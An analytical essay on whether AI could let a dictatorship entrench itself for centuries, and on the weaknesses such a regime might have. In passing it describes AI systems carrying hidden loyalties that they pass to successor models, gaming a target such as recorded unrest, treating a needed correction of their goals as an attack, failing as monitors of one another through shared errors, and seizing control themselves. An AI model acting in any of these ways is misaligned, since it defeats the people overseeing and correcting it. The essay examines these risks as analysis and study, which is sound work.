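*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that a regime can see its opponents clearly and still fail to control them if its enforcers shirk, disobey or change sides. East Germany's leaders had plenty of armed men in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 but did not order them to fire. Iran's leaders did give that order in January, and the regime survived because enough of their forces obeyed it.

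## A regime defended by AI against revolt, coup and invasion

Iran's rulers survived January 2026 because their men fired when ordered to. A ruler who depends on soldiers can't be sure of that in advance, but one with an army of machines might be. Several writers think AI could keep such a ruler, or the ruler's chosen goals, in power for centuries or far longer. No government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, so the writers' case rests on argument, as does most of the case against it.

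### How AI might close every way out

The economist Bryan Caplan asks in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or whether future dictators could learn to prolong it. He posted extracts on Econlib in 2005. The worst regimes of the twentieth century mostly didn't last. Hitler's fell in less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao.

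Caplan argues that a totalitarian state stays totalitarian only if each leader hands over to someone equally committed. As long as freer countries exist, the state has to let its rising officials learn about them or fall behind, and officials who have seen how other people live may lose faith in the regime. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its officials ignorant without falling behind. In a later post on Bet On It, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan adds that revolutions bring fanatics to power, while the stable regimes that follow attract cautious opportunists, who are usually milder. North Korea fits this view poorly, because it has passed power down one family since 1948 without softening much.

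*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists foreign enemies, resistance at home and failed successions as forces that have ended totalitarian regimes. It argues that AI could counter all three.

The ruler would use surveillance, and perhaps reliable lie detection, to prevent revolt by finding organizers before they had a movement. Preventing invasion would require a lead in AI large enough to conquer other countries or frighten them into obedience. A regime might also entrench itself in one large country with technology it had bought, copied or stolen, but its neighbours could still invade.

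Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and that AI that could do those jobs would remove the need. The report is mainly about how a small group could seize power, but machines that obey one person would also protect that person afterwards. They would seem to end the guardianship dilemma, because a strong army would no longer contain officers with ambitions of their own.

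The remaining threat to such a regime is succession. 80,000 Hours mentions that Kim Il-sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young people in the hope of living longer. An AI system told to keep pursuing a dictator's goals could do so after the dictator's death. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do all the mental work people do could preserve a detailed set of goals exactly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years or more.

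Their argument relies on error correction. Suppose a regime stores five copies of its goals in different places, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each year. If machines compare the copies every year and repair any that differ from the majority, the goals are lost only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 10¹⁷ per year. But the method protects only against independent damage. If the founder stated the goals badly, all five copies will contain the same mistake, and comparing them will never correct it.

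### How likely the proponents think it is

In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduces, Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. According to the notes to the 80,000 Hours overview, Caplan would lower the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one.

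80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over about the next century, there is a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the chance over ten centuries would be about 3 per cent, so the two estimates are closer than they look, although they describe somewhat different events. Doubling any one of the three guesses would double the result.

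Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called the claim about lasting lock-in one of the argument's weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he describes his original treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but it shows what AI could do if it worked as intended and covers much less about how a real government would reach that point.

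### The argument that such a regime would be fragile

Carlson and Doyle's theory suggests an objection, which has four premises:

1. The ruler will tune the regime's AI to the threats the ruler expects, namely revolt, coup and invasion.
2. Tuning it to those threats will leave the regime more vulnerable to something else.
3. Sooner or later, that something else will happen.
4. When it does, the regime will fall, because nobody will be able to adapt or repair the damage in time.

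If all four are true, the regime will eventually fall, however well it handles the threats on the ruler's list.

Governments have so far bought AI to deal with threats they already knew about, which fits the claim about tuning. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and Iran installed cameras to catch women breaking the dress code. But a careful ruler could also use an AI capable of commanding an army to look for dangers nobody had thought of, so the regime's defences need not be tuned only to known threats.

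It matters much more whether protecting a regime against some threats makes it more vulnerable to others. Bode's integral can't establish this tradeoff, because the theorem applies to linear feedback loops and nobody has shown that a state is one. A fixed budget can create the tradeoff, but only while the budget is tight.

### What ten times the budget buys

With four crews, the forester's best plan for the two stands of trees loses 0.40 square kilometres on average, or 0.93 if the odds of fire are reversed. With forty crews, the same rule puts thirty at the road and ten in the valley, and the expected loss drops to 0.04, or 0.09 if the odds are reversed. Splitting the original four crews evenly loses 0.50 either way, so a forester with forty crews and a badly wrong forecast still loses less than a fifth as much as one who hedges with four.

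Suppose a third stand, of 5 square kilometres, is missing from the forester's map. It has no crew, so a fire there burns all of it, no matter how many crews are elsewhere. If one fire in a hundred starts there, the stand adds 0.05 square kilometres to the expected loss. That is 11 per cent of the total for the forester with four crews and 56 per cent for the one with forty.

The rich forester's money has made the unmapped stand a larger share of the remaining danger, though no more dangerous than before. If the forester kept one crew free to go anywhere, and it reached the unmapped stand in time, the loss there would fall from 0.05 to 0.01, while the loss in the other two stands would rise by only about 0.001. A rich ruler who spends heavily on machines to counter three known threats is in the same position. Such a ruler would be foolish to ignore other threats, because preparing for them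 would add so little risk from the known ones.

So if AI makes guards and informers plentiful, scarcity is a poor reason to expect new weaknesses. Anyone raising the objection then has to show that the defence itself would create weaknesses.

### The same mistake in every post

The people in a human army differ, so they make different mistakes. If a regime put copies of one model in every barracks, ministry and police station, the copies would all make the same mistake at once, much as one faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed its customers' computers. Buying models from several companies seems to help less than one would expect.

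Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten choices, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

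Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the similarity among accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. People and models are also both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Even so, the result suggests that as a government replaces its models with better ones, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

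Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable and deserved to be turned down by every firm, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent.

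This would matter most to a ruler who uses one AI to check another. If each system misses one plot in ten, and the correlation between their misses is c, the share of plots that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09c.

| Correlation between the two systems' misses | Plots that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 (always the same) | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second system catches fewer than a fifth of the plots the first one missed. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

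*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined shared errors in forecasting, which is closer to what a security service does. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

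That figure is less alarming than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two people guess randomly and independently on questions where half the answers are yes, and their guesses have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8. The models were much better than random guessers, but this measure would have made even unrelated forecasters look alike. Kim and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they compared which wrong answer each model chose.

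Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, and detected no effect. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it tentatively suggests that people can still provide a partly separate check, which a ruler would lose by dismissing them.

Shared error is the best-supported of the blind spots, although the evidence comes from quizzes, résumés and forecasts, not from governing. On its own, this evidence shows how far a mistake would spread, but not that the AIs would make one serious enough to bring down a government.

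### Whom the machines obey

The designers of a machine army have to specify whom it should obey, including when the ruler cannot command. When Hafez al-Assad fell ill in 1983, his brother used the confusion to move troops into Damascus. If a machine army obeys a deputy when the ruler has a stroke, the deputy has a reason to make the ruler ill. If it obeys nobody until the ruler recovers, the state has no commander. Human officers face the same problem, but they can judge for themselves who is in charge, whereas a machine's designers have to decide in advance.

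A ruler defended by AI has to trust the engineers who write it, as earlier rulers had to trust their guards. Davidson et al. warn that a developer or an intruder could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve its owner. AI systems that help train their successors could pass such a loyalty on. The plot might also need very few people. If each conspirator has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a coup that needs 40 officers has about a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs three engineers has about an 86 per cent chance. The ruler could watch three engineers much more closely than 40 officers, but would need other engineers to understand what they were doing.

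The machines could also follow the ruler's instructions as written but not as intended. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A system told to minimize recorded unrest could record less of it without reducing the unrest itself. A more capable system with badly specified goals might take control itself, and a ruler who had replaced all the soldiers with machines would have nobody left to stop it.

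This would be a failure of the defence itself in the strict sense, since a regime's soldiers or machines can be corrupted only if it has them. So far no case supports this argument. It still seems to me the most serious of the possible weaknesses, because a machine army lets so few commands control so much power.

### Bad news, slow decline and missing experts

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin ask why so many dictatorships end in disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam's invasion of Kuwait. In their theory, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. The more a ruler represses, the more dangerous it is for him to lose power, so he picks loyal subordinates over competent ones and gets worse advice.

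AI could give rulers more honest advice because, unlike Saddam's officers, an AI adviser has no career or family to protect. But a ruler who dislikes bad news can have the adviser retrained until it stops reporting any. Even an honest adviser has to rely on what frightened people are willing to reveal. Disastrous decisions also don't always end a regime. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the Communist Party still governs China.

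A system built to detect plots will not detect slower dangers such as a falling birth rate, a drying river or a growing debt. An AI with fixed goals may still be able to change its methods, however, and could respond to a drying river as well as any government ministry. It would have more trouble adapting if its goals prescribed its methods, for example if an official ideology dictated how people must farm.

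Rulers also have reasons to slow down changes to their own systems. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that since March 2022, China has required large online platforms to register details of any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion, and to update the registration when they change the algorithm. Major changes can trigger a security review. Such checks make it harder for anyone to tamper with a system, but they also delay repairs.

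A country may also lose the people who can improvise when its systems fail. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, engineers had to repair many computers by hand. If machines ran a country's power stations and supply lines for fifty years, few people would remember how to run them without the machines. The ruler might welcome this, since people who can run a city without the official system could also run one against the ruler's wishes. No one knows how quickly these skills would fade, and a ruler could pay people to practise them.

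### What a careful ruler could do about it

The ruler could use AI to look for threats that nobody has listed, by simulating thousands of coups, famines and computer failures. But a simulation contains only what its designers or its AI put into it, and a search can find many weaknesses without showing that none are left. Experience with Go programs suggests that some would remain, since even after nine rounds of training against new opponents, KataGo could still lose to another new one. That comparison overstates the chances of a regime's opponents, because KataGo's attackers could practise against a copy of it as often as they liked, while revolutionaries would have very few chances to rehearse.

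Reserves would be cheap, as the forty crews showed, but reserves of human troops bring back the guardianship dilemma. A large reserve of machines is safe if the machines are loyal, but increases the danger to the regime if they aren't.

For diversity, the ruler could commission several AI systems with different designs and training data, but would have to measure how much their errors overlapped and pay to make them more independent. The ruler would also need a rule for resolving disagreements between them. If two out of three systems can overrule the third, anyone who corrupts two controls the army, but if any one system can veto an order, a single fault can paralyse the army. The ruler still has better odds with several systems than with one, and Saddam and Assad both lasted a long time by playing rival forces off against each other.

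An AI-run state could repair itself after an unexpected shock, which is the best argument against the claim that such a shock would be fatal. It could restore a clean copy of its software, as Cloudflare did, and keep spare factories to rebuild its machines. It could also make concessions under pressure, as China's government did over Covid.

A regime that wants its goals to last has to stop anyone from altering them, but a system built to do that may treat a needed correction as an attack. If the ruler keeps a master key that allows corrections, anyone who steals it can alter the goals too. Restoring an old copy doesn't help if the original goals were the problem. No one has proved that this conflict between permanence and correction is unavoidable, and requiring several people to approve each correction would reduce it. But adding machines does not remove it, so it is probably a more lasting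 source of fragility than a shortage of guards.

The objection therefore holds, but more narrowly than its four premises suggest. A well-resourced regime could probably cope with random breakdowns and new versions of familiar threats. It would be much more vulnerable to a shared error or a misdirected loyalty, because either could disable the guards, the reserves and the repair crews at the same time.

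### Fragile does not mean short-lived

Even a regime with a fatal weakness may last a long time if the shock that exposes it is rare. If the chance of a fatal shock is h each year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, and the half-life, the time by which half of such regimes would have fallen, is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − h).

| Yearly chance of a fatal shock | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
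|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

The premise that an unexpected shock will eventually come is true at every rate in the table, but the difference between 69 years and 693 matters far more to anyone living under the regime.

AI could make a regime more fragile to unexpected shocks and longer-lived at the same time. Suppose a dictatorship faces a yearly risk of 2 per cent from coups, 1 per cent each from revolt and invasion, and 0.1 per cent from everything else. The total is about 4.1 per cent, which gives a half-life of 17 years. Suppose AI then cuts the three familiar risks to a hundredth, but the new defences triple the risk from everything else, to 0.3 per cent. The total is now 0.34 per cent, and the half-life is about 200 years. Nearly nine-tenths of the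 remaining danger comes from unexpected shocks, which is consistent with the fragility argument, yet the regime's expected lifetime is 12 times as long. To cancel the gain, the new defences would have to raise the risk from everything else about fortyfold.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Uncertainty about them tends to raise the chance that the regime lasts a very long time. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. A regime with the average risk, about 0.5 per cent, would have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. But the chance given the uncertainty is 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 0.01 per cent. Someone who thinks such a regime would probably be fragile, but isn't sure, should therefore still take seriously the possibility that it would last a very long time.

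The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same every year. It might fall as the regime repaired its weaknesses, or rise as conditions moved away from those its founders knew. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an average risk below one in 1.4 million a year. The written history of states covers only about five thousand years, which is too short a record to show whether a risk that small is achievable.

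An older version of the 80,000 Hours overview put the danger well below Caplan's 5 per cent, on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be perpetual. That is probably right, but Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years. A regime would have an even chance of lasting that long if its risk of falling were about 0.07 per cent a year.

### Would collapse free anyone?

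Oppression can continue after a regime falls. If an engineer or a general captured the machines, the new ruler would inherit the cameras, the weapons and the files on every citizen, all in working order. Corrupting the machines' loyalty could remove one dictator after another without changing much for anyone else. A machine that took power for itself would not free people either.

If the machines broke down instead, there might be nobody left in control. People could then organize without fear, but they might also lose the systems that supplied their food, water and medicine, with few experts left to run them by hand. The outcome would depend on how much of the economy the same software ran, and on whether other countries were able and willing to help. No outside help would be available if the regime had conquered the whole world.

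The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the older 80,000 Hours page quotes, judges such regimes by what is possible after they end. If humanity still has all its chances, he calls the period "a dark age in our story". If humanity is by then far more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover, he counts the regime as an existential catastrophe, even though it did not last forever. By that standard, a regime's fragility could make things worse if its fall also ruined everyone else.

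The Soviet Union and China became less oppressive without first collapsing, when successors such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping chose to govern differently from Stalin and Mao. An AI that carried out a dead founder's wishes exactly would prevent any successor from making that choice.
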